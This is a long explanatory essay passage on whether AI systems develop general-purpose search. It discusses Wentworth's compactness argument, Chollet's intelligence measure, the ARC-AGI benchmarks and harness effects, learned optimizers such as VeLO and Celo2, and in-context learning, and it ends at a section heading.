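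Newell distinguished between searching for a solution and searching memory for knowledge that helps to find it. A solver builds possible solutions as it goes, and their number can grow very quickly. Its memory already exists and can be indexed, so lookup can stay fast even when the memory is large. Newell thought an intelligent program needs both kinds of search, and he considered the dispute settled by 1980.

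Rosenbloom and colleagues, who developed Soar, acknowledge that a uniform design is usually weaker and less efficient than a set of modules tuned to individual tasks. They kept the uniform design and tried to recover the lost power by adding knowledge, either by hand or through learning, rather than expecting the method alone to be powerful. Soar's single learning mechanism still serves every task, while tuning a specialized module improves only that module. Whether the uniform design is worthwhile depends on how many tasks there are and how much of the knowledge for one helps with another.

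### Whether training favours a shared method

Wentworth argues that training pushes a neural network towards methods that work across tasks, even if nobody intends it. A solution that needs fewer of the network's weights leaves more of them free to take any value, so it occupies a larger share of all possible settings and training is more likely to find it. If the network has to handle many different tasks, the most compact solution will tend to consist of a few general pieces rather than many special ones. The basic argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which points out that a network can encode how to search for good behaviour instead of the behaviour itself.

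A toy calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose every weight that matters must lie in one particular half of its range, and the other weights can take any value. A solution that uses k weights then fills a fraction 2^−k of all settings. Suppose also that each specialist needs 40 weights, while a shared method needs 100 plus 5 for each task.

| Tasks | Weights for specialists | Weights for a shared method | More common solution |
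|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 110 | specialists, by a factor of 2³⁰ |
| 3 | 120 | 115 | shared method, by a factor of 2⁵ |
| 10 | 400 | 150 | shared method, by a factor of 2²⁵⁰ |

With two tasks, Wentworth's argument predicts specialized methods. His conclusion requires tasks that are varied enough, as he says, and a network that can represent the shared method. It also assumes that training rewards compactness.

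Ivan Vendrov disputed that assumption in a comment on the post. He thinks the standard explanation for why large networks generalise involves weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every training step. Weight decay favours a small L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, rather than a short description. The solution with the smaller norm can have the longer description. For example, if one solution uses 10,000 weights of size 0.01 with an irregular pattern of plus and minus signs, its squared weights add up to 1. If another uses a single weight of 2, the sum is 4. Weight decay therefore favours the first solution, even though describing it takes 10,000 signs. However, Vendrov also cites an experiment in which weight decay slowly replaced memorised answers with a general algorithm, so a small norm and a general method can go together.

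He also thought the argument led to a false prediction. If most weights of a model like GPT-3 were free, people should be able to train a copy with 10 to 100 times fewer weights to do the same job. He wrote in 2022 that, in practice, performance dropped sharply once the number of weights was cut by about half.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half its directions free would already be remarkably large. A free direction also doesn't always correspond to a weight that can be deleted. If only the product of two weights matters, training can raise one and lower the other without changing the result, but setting either to zero destroys it. Bushnaq also had unfinished mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of pressure are related. In his analysis, solutions fill more of the space of settings if the network computes fewer independent features, and he expected a penalty on large weights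 to reduce the number of features. Vendrov said he would change his mind if the two pressures turned out to be roughly equivalent.

Another of Wentworth's arguments doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The subproblems of a recursive search have different goals, so one search that can be retargeted to each goal is more compact than a separate fixed search for each subproblem. Vendrov agreed that this favours algorithms like A*, but only in recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has its own weights, so a search that runs in several layers would need a copy in each.

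Although Vendrov rejected the compactness argument, the post made him think trained networks were more likely to contain A*-like algorithms, despite the extra computation these need. Relaxation persuaded him because it shows that a solver can have a general way of producing heuristics.

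## Handling goals and environments that are new to the solver

A solver that works on many known problems may still fail on one that nobody anticipated when building or training it. Whether it fails depends on what is new about the problem. For example, suppose a pathfinder with fixed code takes a road map, a start and a destination, and runs A* with straight-line distance as its heuristic.

| What is new | Example | What the pathfinder does |
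|---|---|---|
| The instance | A map of another country, with a start and a destination | Finds the shortest route |
| The goal, in a known environment | The longest drive from Los Angeles to Seattle that visits no city twice | Still returns the shortest route, because its input has no place for the new goal |
| The combination of known goals | Stops in Las Vegas and Portland on the way to Seattle | Finds each stretch but can't choose the order |
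| The environment, with unknown rules | A town without a map, where the driver has to find out what the signs mean and where to go | Can't start |

A change of destination is a new goal too, but one that the pathfinder's goal language can express.

For the trip with two stops, a person could run the pathfinder on each stretch and compare the totals for the two orders. Going to Las Vegas first takes 1,465 miles, and going to Portland first takes 1,015 + 1,020 + 1,123 = 3,158 miles. Ten stops have 3,628,800 possible orders, so most of the problem is choosing the order, which the pathfinder doesn't do.

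In the town without a map, the pathfinder lacks the list of roads and the test for success. A solver could learn both by driving around, then use A* to find a route. Wentworth's definition of search doesn't include gathering this information, so a solver that fails in an unknown environment may still have a general search process but not have learned what to search through.

### New to the program or new to its designer

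A problem can be new to a program but not to the person who wrote it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines system-centric generalization as success in situations that the system hasn't met, and developer-aware generalization as success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. He imagines an engineer who studies a task from an IQ test, works out the solution and writes it as a program. The program then passes the test using only the engineer's intelligence.

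Training data can prepare a solver for particular situations, just as an engineer's foresight can. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge table of game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the program could play any video game well and still be useless elsewhere. He also cites OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, it took only days for players who weren't champions to find reliable ways to beat it.

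Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Each task contributes, in words,

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the full formula is

I = Avg_T [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- Avg_T is the average over all tasks T in a chosen scope.
- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
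- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula after which the system reaches θ_T, so a system that often fails to learn the task scores lower.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge that the system starts with.
- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that it receives during training.
- GD is the generalization difficulty, which is high if the system's initial knowledge and the behaviour that was best in training are of little help in the test.

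Chollet measures P, E and GD by the lengths of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task. H(S) is its length, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when given X. Then

P = (H(S) − H(S | system)) / H(S)

GD = H(S | system, B) / H(S)

where "system" is the system before training and B is the shortest program that does as well as possible in the training situations. E adds up, over all training steps, how much each step shortens what is still missing from S, again as a fraction of H(S).

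Suppose the shortest solution has 1,000 bits and two systems both learn the task. The first starts with 100 relevant bits, receives 200 in training, and has a generalization difficulty of 0.6. With θ_T and ω_T set to 1, it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second starts with 600 bits that its designer built in, also receives 200 in training, and has a generalization difficulty of only 0.2, so it scores 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. The table for a single maze contains its whole solution from the start, so its generalization difficulty and score are both 0.

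Generalization difficulty depends on how far the test departs from the training. Chollet gives the example of a system that learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The rule "true if the number is above 0" is very short and fits both cases, but it fails if the next case is −0.1 with the label "true". A program that stores both cases and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly, but it is longer.

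No program can compute H for every string, so nobody can simply calculate a system's score. The formula also leaves out computing time, which Chollet mentions as a possible addition, so a claim of generality still needs to state a time budget. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the broad everyday notion of intelligence is just the efficient acquisition of skill, but accepts this efficiency as one sign of intelligence.

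The formula's scope matters because even people are general only within limits. Chollet cites research on the travelling salesman problem in which people found nearly the shortest round trip through a small set of points. When asked for the longest trip instead, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet turned these ideas into a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The benchmark limits experience to those few examples, and priors to what Chollet, following a theory in developmental psychology, thinks people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some pursue goals. Every task has a different rule,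 so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has the same format, but its tasks combine several rules.

| Version | Time or number of tries for people | High verified AI score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 30 seconds per task | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 300 seconds per task | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 8 minutes per successful attempt at a game | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra |

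The human times come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores for Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 model, come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The two figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from two ways of running the test.

Early progress on the first version of ARC-AGI relied heavily on human foresight. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a brute-force search through programs built from parts that people had written for such puzzles. Language models that reason before answering have since done much better, but the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that their training covered the benchmark too thoroughly, since a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and use a program to check the solutions. As evidence, the Foundation notes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think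 used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version consists of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as a change from static to interactive reasoning. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, and has to find out what they do. The first level of each game is easy. *Schema* (2026) points out that later levels recombine the game's mechanics into harder puzzles. The benchmark therefore tests how players handle both unknown rules and new combinations of rules they have already learned.

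The Foundation's designers also tested whether two games were too similar by checking whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If each separate solution took 2,000 lines, a joint solution of 2,000 lines or fewer would suggest the games were too similar.

A player's score depends on the number of actions used. For each level,

score = (h / a)²

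where a is the player's number of actions, h is that of a typical successful human, and h/a can't count for more than 1.15. A player who needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a player who matches the human on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

Counting actions is one way to measure experience in Chollet's sense. Computation between actions isn't counted, so an agent can do any amount of it before each move.

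The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not solve them all. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, Opus 5 reached 30.2%, beating the previous record of 7.8% set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's results followed in September.

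### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. Both results are for the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish.

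| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same model, so the difference must come from what the harness retains. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed the history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI's result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests because it comes from games that anyone can study.

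According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that anyone can use through a company's programming interface but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. A harness from Duke University shows why. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in mind, then tested them on other games. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

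Astra's adapter keeps and condenses information in the same way for every game, so a designer's knowledge of the games is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, Astra can work out new rules but loses much of what it has learned when its memory is poor. If so, the generality belongs to the model and its memory together. Human testers also remember their earlier moves and thoughts, so the adapter is the closer comparison in that respect. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should succeed in the Standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down.

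The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses the bottom row of the table. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of the gain.

The high score could still be partly due to developers anticipating this kind of game during training. Companies have known the format since the Foundation released a preview in 2025, and they can train models on similar games. There is some evidence that this happened with Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this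 fits training on data from the same genre, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

### New heuristics or the same few

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, so it didn't succeed by trying moves at random. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols.

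These tools bear on Nathan Helm-Burger's proposal, in a comment on Wentworth's post, to judge a problem-solver's generality by whether it generates heuristics. He expected an agent that can generate new heuristics for the problem at hand to do far better on novel tasks than one that has discovered a few and keeps reusing them. He left open what kind of problem set would distinguish the two.

Suppose a robot on a 100 × 100 grid has to get from column 10 to column 95 in the same row, a distance of 85 moves. An agent that always uses Manhattan distance as its heuristic finds the route at once. An agent that works out a heuristic from the rules arrives at the same heuristic, so we can't tell the two agents apart on this problem.

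Now change one rule, so that a robot that leaves the grid on the left comes back on the right, and likewise at the top and bottom. The shortest route now goes left and takes 15 moves. Suppose three agents use A* on the new grid:

| Agent | Heuristic | Route found | Squares explored before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses its old heuristic | Manhattan distance | 85 moves | 85 |
| Has no heuristic | 0 everywhere | 15 moves | At least 421 |
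| Derives one from the new rules | Manhattan distance, the shorter way round | 15 moves | 15 |

A test therefore needs rules that make familiar heuristics misleading but still allow an agent to derive a good one. It also has to measure how much searching each agent does, since the agent without a heuristic finds the best route too. The test needs many different rule changes that the agent's developers don't know in advance, because an agent might already have a heuristic that fits some of them. For example, it might know the wrap-around distance because many old video games have maps that wrap around. With enough changes, an agent that relies on heuristics it already has should start to fail or fall back on blind search, while one that generates new heuristics should keep its advantage.

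ARC-AGI-3 meets only some of these requirements. Its games are new and hidden, but its scoring doesn't count the computation between actions. An agent that has worked out the rules can search blindly in its own model of the game and score as well as one with an excellent heuristic. Astra's tools suggest it can build what a new game needs, but it may have learned route-finding programs from textbooks, where they are common. To separate an agent's heuristic for a new game from a standard search program, a tester could ask each agent for its heuristic, run the same A* program with it, and count the states explored.

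### Pressure from unforeseen situations

Helm-Burger's test is meant to detect an ability, and Thane Ruthenis gave a reason why agents might acquire it. Wentworth had argued that training favours general search because it is compact, and Ruthenis added that the environment also selects for it. Agents often meet situations for which they can't have memorised a correct or nearly correct response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can solve new problems survive. He called this a direct pressure towards generality, not merely a bias. The pressure is stronger if agents have to survive in whole environments that are new to them, and he suspects human intelligence evolved this way. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this point.

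Ruthenis adds that machine learning already does something similar by not repeating training examples. But new examples from a familiar source may require only what Chollet calls local generalization, the ability to handle more cases of a known kind. The argument also holds only if general search is the easiest way to survive. Simple habits that work in many places, such as moving away from danger or trying things until something helps, might be enough.

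*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that DeepMind trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with automatically generated landscapes, objects and games. Goals combined simple conditions, such as holding a certain object or being able to see another player, and the agent received its goal as an input. The last generation of agents trained on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes.

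The researchers then tested the agents on tasks they had kept out of training. The agents scored on all the automatically generated ones except a few that people couldn't solve either. They could also take part in hand-designed games, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. With half an hour of extra training, they learned some difficult new tasks that agents starting from scratch couldn't learn.

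However, the agents often didn't seem to know the best thing to do. They tried things and changed their surroundings until they reached a state that met the goal. Such experimenting works for many goals, which supports Ruthenis's claim that novelty produces generality, but it isn't evidence that the agents were searching for plans. The hand-made games also used the same kinds of objects and conditions as the training, so most of what was new was the specific instances and combinations.

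Ada, the agent in DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also had to deal with unknown rules. In an extended version of XLand, bringing two objects together could turn them into another object, and Ada had to find out which pairs did this by experimenting. It could make several attempts at each task and remember the earlier ones. On hand-made tasks it hadn't seen, it improved about as quickly as human players by learning from its recent experience, while its weights stayed fixed.

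Later projects have tested agents on tasks less like those they trained on. Agents in *Kinetix* (2024) trained on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics tasks, then solved some human-designed tasks without further training. DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 (2025), which follows instructions in video games, in worlds newly generated by another AI system, Genie 3. These tests reduce one weakness of the XLand tests, in which one generator with a fixed set of parts produced both the training tasks and most of the held-out tasks. Chollet had made the same objection to earlier benchmarks that tested agents on new levels of a familiar game, because developers with access to the generator can produce as much training data as they like.

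## Learned optimizers and how far they transfer

Researchers can judge how new a test is more easily for a learned optimizer than for most other trained systems, because they choose every task the optimizer trains on. They can change one thing about a task and see whether the optimizer still works.

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. It is a search process that looks for weights with a low loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. The loss function is the goal specification for this search.

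### Replacing the update rule

Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, repeats one line of arithmetic:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α∇f(θ_t)

Here θ_t stands for the weights after t steps, f is the loss, and the gradient ∇f gives the slope of the loss for each weight. The user chooses the learning rate α. Suppose a single weight has the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the slope is −6, so with α = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. With α = 1.1 it jumps to 6.6 and the loss rises to 12.96. People therefore usually try several learning rates. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to adjust the step for each weight.

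A learned optimizer replaces the arithmetic with a small neural network g, which has weights φ of its own:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + g_t(∇f(θ_t), φ)

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, looked for the φ that makes this outer objective as small as possible:

L(φ) = E_f [ Σ_t w_t f(θ_t) ]

E_f averages over the training tasks, each of which is a loss function to minimise. The sum runs over the steps of a training run, and w_t sets how much the loss at step t counts. If only the last step counted, the earlier steps would give no information for improving φ, so the researchers set every w_t to 1. Improving φ is called meta-training. It takes many training runs, and the researchers used Adam for it.

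The network g updates each weight separately, using the same parameters φ but a separate memory for each, so it can be applied to networks of any size. A learned optimizer of this kind can therefore be run on any loss function with a gradient, just as gradient descent can. Meta-training affects only which of these problems it solves. Andrychowicz and his co-authors cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to specialise in one class of problems.

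### Success close to the training task

The main test used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with one layer of 20 sigmoid units. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After meta-training on runs of 100 steps, the learned optimizer beat Adam and three other hand-designed optimizers, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate of each. They then changed one part of the setup at a time.

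| Change from the training task | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 steps instead of 100 | Still ahead of the hand-designed optimizers |
| 40 units instead of 20 | Still ahead |
| Two layers instead of one | Still ahead |
| ReLU instead of sigmoid | Failed |

ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its slope is 0 or 1, while a sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so the optimizer receives different gradients. The new network was no larger than the old one, and the task was still to recognise digits. Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed the learned optimizer's failure to the change in learning dynamics.

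In another experiment, the optimizer learned to redraw photographs in the style of one painting. It then worked for a different style and for images with four times as many pixels. But an image classifier with two types of layer needed a separate optimizer network for each type.

### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to widen the range of tasks a learned optimizer can handle by training it on a much larger set of tasks. A program generated each task by randomly choosing a network type, dataset, loss function and size, then often altered the result, for instance by changing the numerical precision. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks). VeLO takes the gradients, the current loss and the fraction of the run completed as inputs, so it can make smaller updates towards the end. The user doesn't set a learning rate but has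 to specify the number of steps in advance.

The team tested VeLO on VeLOdrome, their set of 83 small tasks. VeLO trained each network for 10,000 steps, and the team then measured how many steps Adam needed to reach the same loss with the best of 15 learning rates. Adam needed more steps on every task, more than four times as many on about half, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, with different settings.

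The VeLOdrome tasks resemble the training tasks, so these results are weak evidence of distant transfer. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. It also did well on some kinds of problems it had never trained on, such as finding objects in images.

Metz and colleagues describe the failures too:

- VeLO fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million weights. Few of its training tasks were even 5% of that size.
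- It got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest it had met in meta-training.
- If a user extended a finished run, the loss often jumped or slowly rose.
- On a reinforcement-learning task, a simulated four-legged robot reached a much lower reward than with Adam. With a second training method, it learned only to stand still.

On one task, predicting the properties of crystals, VeLO's result was worse after 200,000 steps than after fewer steps. VeLO therefore benefits from extra computation only within the range of run lengths used in its meta-training.

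### The re-evaluation

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four MLCommons tasks against five hand-designed optimizers, all with default settings. For each task, they measured how soon each optimizer reached one target on the training data and another on validation data, which the network hadn't seen. An optimizer that is the fastest on every task gets a speed score of 1.

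| Optimizer | Training targets reached in time | Speed score | Validation targets reached in time | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 1 of 4 | 0.16 | 3 of 4 | 0.74 |

Adam was much faster at lowering the training loss, even though VeLO was meta-trained to lower it. VeLO's lead on validation data may be partly accidental. On several of these tasks, training for too many steps makes a network worse on new data. VeLO is less likely to do this in the same amount of time because its steps take longer.

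The last row also undermines the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. With its expected training length set to the full number of steps, VeLO reached the training target on a task with molecules but missed the one on advertising clicks. With the length set to 75% of that number, it missed the molecule target and reached the advertising one.

Four tasks is a small sample, and the two studies sometimes disagree. The original team found VeLO behind Adam on only one MLCommons task, the graph network for molecules, yet Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO reached the lowest training loss on that task after a fixed number of steps. Adam looked stronger overall in the re-evaluation even though only the original team had tuned it, so tuning can't explain the difference. Rezk and colleagues suspect that their default learning-rate schedule for Adam was better than any the original tuning had found.

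VeLO's meta-training saves compute overall only if VeLO trains models faster than Adam. If a typical run takes one TPU-month with Adam and VeLO halves that, VeLO needs 8,000 runs to save as much compute as its meta-training used.

### Larger networks and longer runs

Later work meta-trained optimizers with much less compute. *Celo* (2025) focuses on transfer from a small set of training tasks and states that learned optimizers need more work before production use. Its successor, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), needed only 4.5 hours of meta-training on one graphics processor (GPU). It used four training tasks, each a small network that classifies images of 8 × 8 pixels, in runs of at most 2,000 steps.

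Celo2 learns less than VeLO, because the user chooses the learning rate and the optimizer learns only how to divide each step among the weights. Celo2 removes the overall size of a step by dividing the network's output by its root mean square. For example, (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become about (0.85, 1.13). The optimizer therefore can't learn a step size that suits only small tasks. During meta-training, the researchers also rescaled the weights of the practice networks at random, which made the gradients more varied. Without the rescaling, the loss on a language model with 30 million weights was 4.42 instead of 3.81.

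The result transferred a long way:

- It trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger than those in meta-training, and beat both tuned AdamW (a version of Adam) and VeLO.
- It trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in meta-training, again with better results than both.
- On Atari video games, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving early.

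Some of this success comes from hand-designed parts. Celo2 uses AdamW for some of the weights and a processing step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. A version without either was stable on a language model with 124 million weights but did worse. On the same model, the best version of Celo2 and tuned Muon ended with almost identical losses, 3.3559 and 3.3564. Moudgil and colleagues also tried seven learning rates for each new task, so Celo2 needs about as much tuning on a new task as AdamW does.

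Long runs are difficult because small errors in the updates add up. Ordinary meta-training also spends too much time on the early part of a run. Even if an optimizer already handles the first 2,000 steps well, every practice run that starts from random weights repeats them before reaching the hard part. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, therefore save the state at which a practice run reached its lowest loss, just before it stalled or went wrong, and start many later runs from there.

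Meta-training was unstable when it started with the hard part, so the learned optimizer first imitates an expert, either AdamW or Muon. The weights after each step are a mixture of the expert's result and the learned optimizer's, and the expert's share shrinks steadily. It is three quarters when meta-training is a quarter done and zero by the end.

With this training, which took less than seven GPU-hours, Celo2 beat AdamW on all the large tasks. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but lost to it at 1.3 billion. On image classification, the learned optimizers needed much stronger data augmentation (more random changes to the training images) than AdamW, so adapting them to a new task required more than choosing a learning rate. The tests by Huang and colleagues show that a learned optimizer can transfer across a factor of a million in size, but that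 the best hand-designed optimizer can still overtake it as the network grows.

### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards but has no ready-made loss function, so a hand-written rule turns the rewards into something it can learn from. Many such rules have the agent predict its future reward. If it predicts 5, then receives a reward of 1 and predicts 6 more, the rule moves the first prediction from 5 towards 1 + 6 = 7.

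*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind researchers replaced this part with a neural network. The network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss for both the agent's predictions and its choice of actions. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the search covers what an agent should predict as well as how it should learn from those predictions. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had the same aim. An ordinary optimizer still uses the loss to update the agent's weights, so this network and Celo2 replace different parts of training.

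The rule starts as a network with random weights. A large population of agents learns with it, each in its own environment, and the researchers compute how the rule should change for the agents to earn more reward. They ran this procedure on two sets of environments:

- Disco57 came from 57 Atari games. The team then tested it on ProcGen, a set of automatically generated games, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks.
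- Disco103 came from the Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 together. The team tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Oh and colleagues report that the rules beat or roughly matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The rules also did well in environments with observations and actions very different from those used for discovery, and for agents with many more weights. ProcGen and DMLab-30 are evidence of transfer only for Disco57, because Disco103 was trained on them. Performance rose as the number, variety and complexity of the training environments increased, but all three increased together between 57 and 103 environments, so we can't tell from that comparison which helped most.

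Discovering Disco103 took a lot of compute, but applying it to a new task seems to take little extra work. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the discovery used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. GREMLIN follows the same procedure on a smaller scale, with about 225 million agent steps compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, though its agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) applied Disco103 to groups of agents on two tasks, flocking in wind and navigation. Settings chosen by a search did not clearly outperform the defaults on either task.

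### What plain gradient descent already does

Gradient descent meets several of the criteria for general-purpose search without any meta-training. To give it a new goal, a user changes only the loss function. The same update rule can train image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, including those with network architectures invented after the rule was first used. It also gets its guidance from the new problem. Near the current weights, the loss is almost linear, and the gradient gives the direction of steepest descent. Using this linear approximation resembles relaxation, although the approximation can be misleading further away.

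| Optimizer or rule | Goals it accepts | What the user sets for a new task | Furthest success reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Any differentiable loss | Learning rate | Many kinds of network |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Any differentiable loss | Nothing, if the task is similar | Twice the units or steps; four times the pixels |
| VeLO | Any differentiable loss | Number of steps | New kinds of network, up to about 500 million weights |
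| Celo2 | Any differentiable loss | Learning rate | Tasks a million times larger, runs 25 times longer |
| Disco103 | Any reward | Little, on the two tasks tested | Three environments unlike those in its training |

The second column therefore can't show that meta-training made an optimizer more general. Meta-training can add speed, but the useful measure of generality is the range of tasks on which the learned rule beats a hand-written one with the same amount of tuning. The 2016 optimizer lost its advantage when the activation function changed. Celo2 keeps its advantage over a far wider range, but partly because it leaves the learning rate to the user, as gradient descent does.

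None of these rules helps with a problem like the lock whose dials don't click. If the loss is the same for every setting of the weights except in one tiny region, the gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so gradient descent doesn't move, and a learned optimizer that reads the gradient gets no direction from it either. Disco103 doesn't need a differentiable goal, but neither do hand-written rules for reinforcement learning. Under any of them, an agent working on the lock earns no reward until it happens to try the right combination.

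## In-context learning and the shift from recalling tasks to solving new ones

The learned optimizers and rules described so far change the weights of the network they train. During in-context learning, the weights stay fixed, and a network gets better at a task because its input contains examples of it. If a language model's prompt lists five film reviews, each marked "good" or "bad", the model can usually mark a sixth in the same way.

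*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes a set of examples and a new input and returns a prediction, with predictions improving as the set grows. A network that does this with fixed weights contains a learning algorithm, although nobody programmed one.

But a network can also do well on a prompt by recognising a task from its training. Suppose every task is to predict y from x, where y = wx plus a little noise, and a network has trained only on w = 1 and w = −1. Its prompt now contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) from a new task with w = 2, and it has to predict y for x = 3.

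- If the network recalls, it picks the training task that fits the examples better, w = 1, and predicts 3.
- If the network learns, it fits a slope of about 2 to the examples and predicts about 6.

More examples from the new task don't help a network that recalls training tasks, because w = 1 remains the better of its two options. Both strategies work on the training tasks, so good results there don't show which one a network uses. It is hard to tell which tasks are new to a language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Researchers have therefore studied the question in small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

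### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

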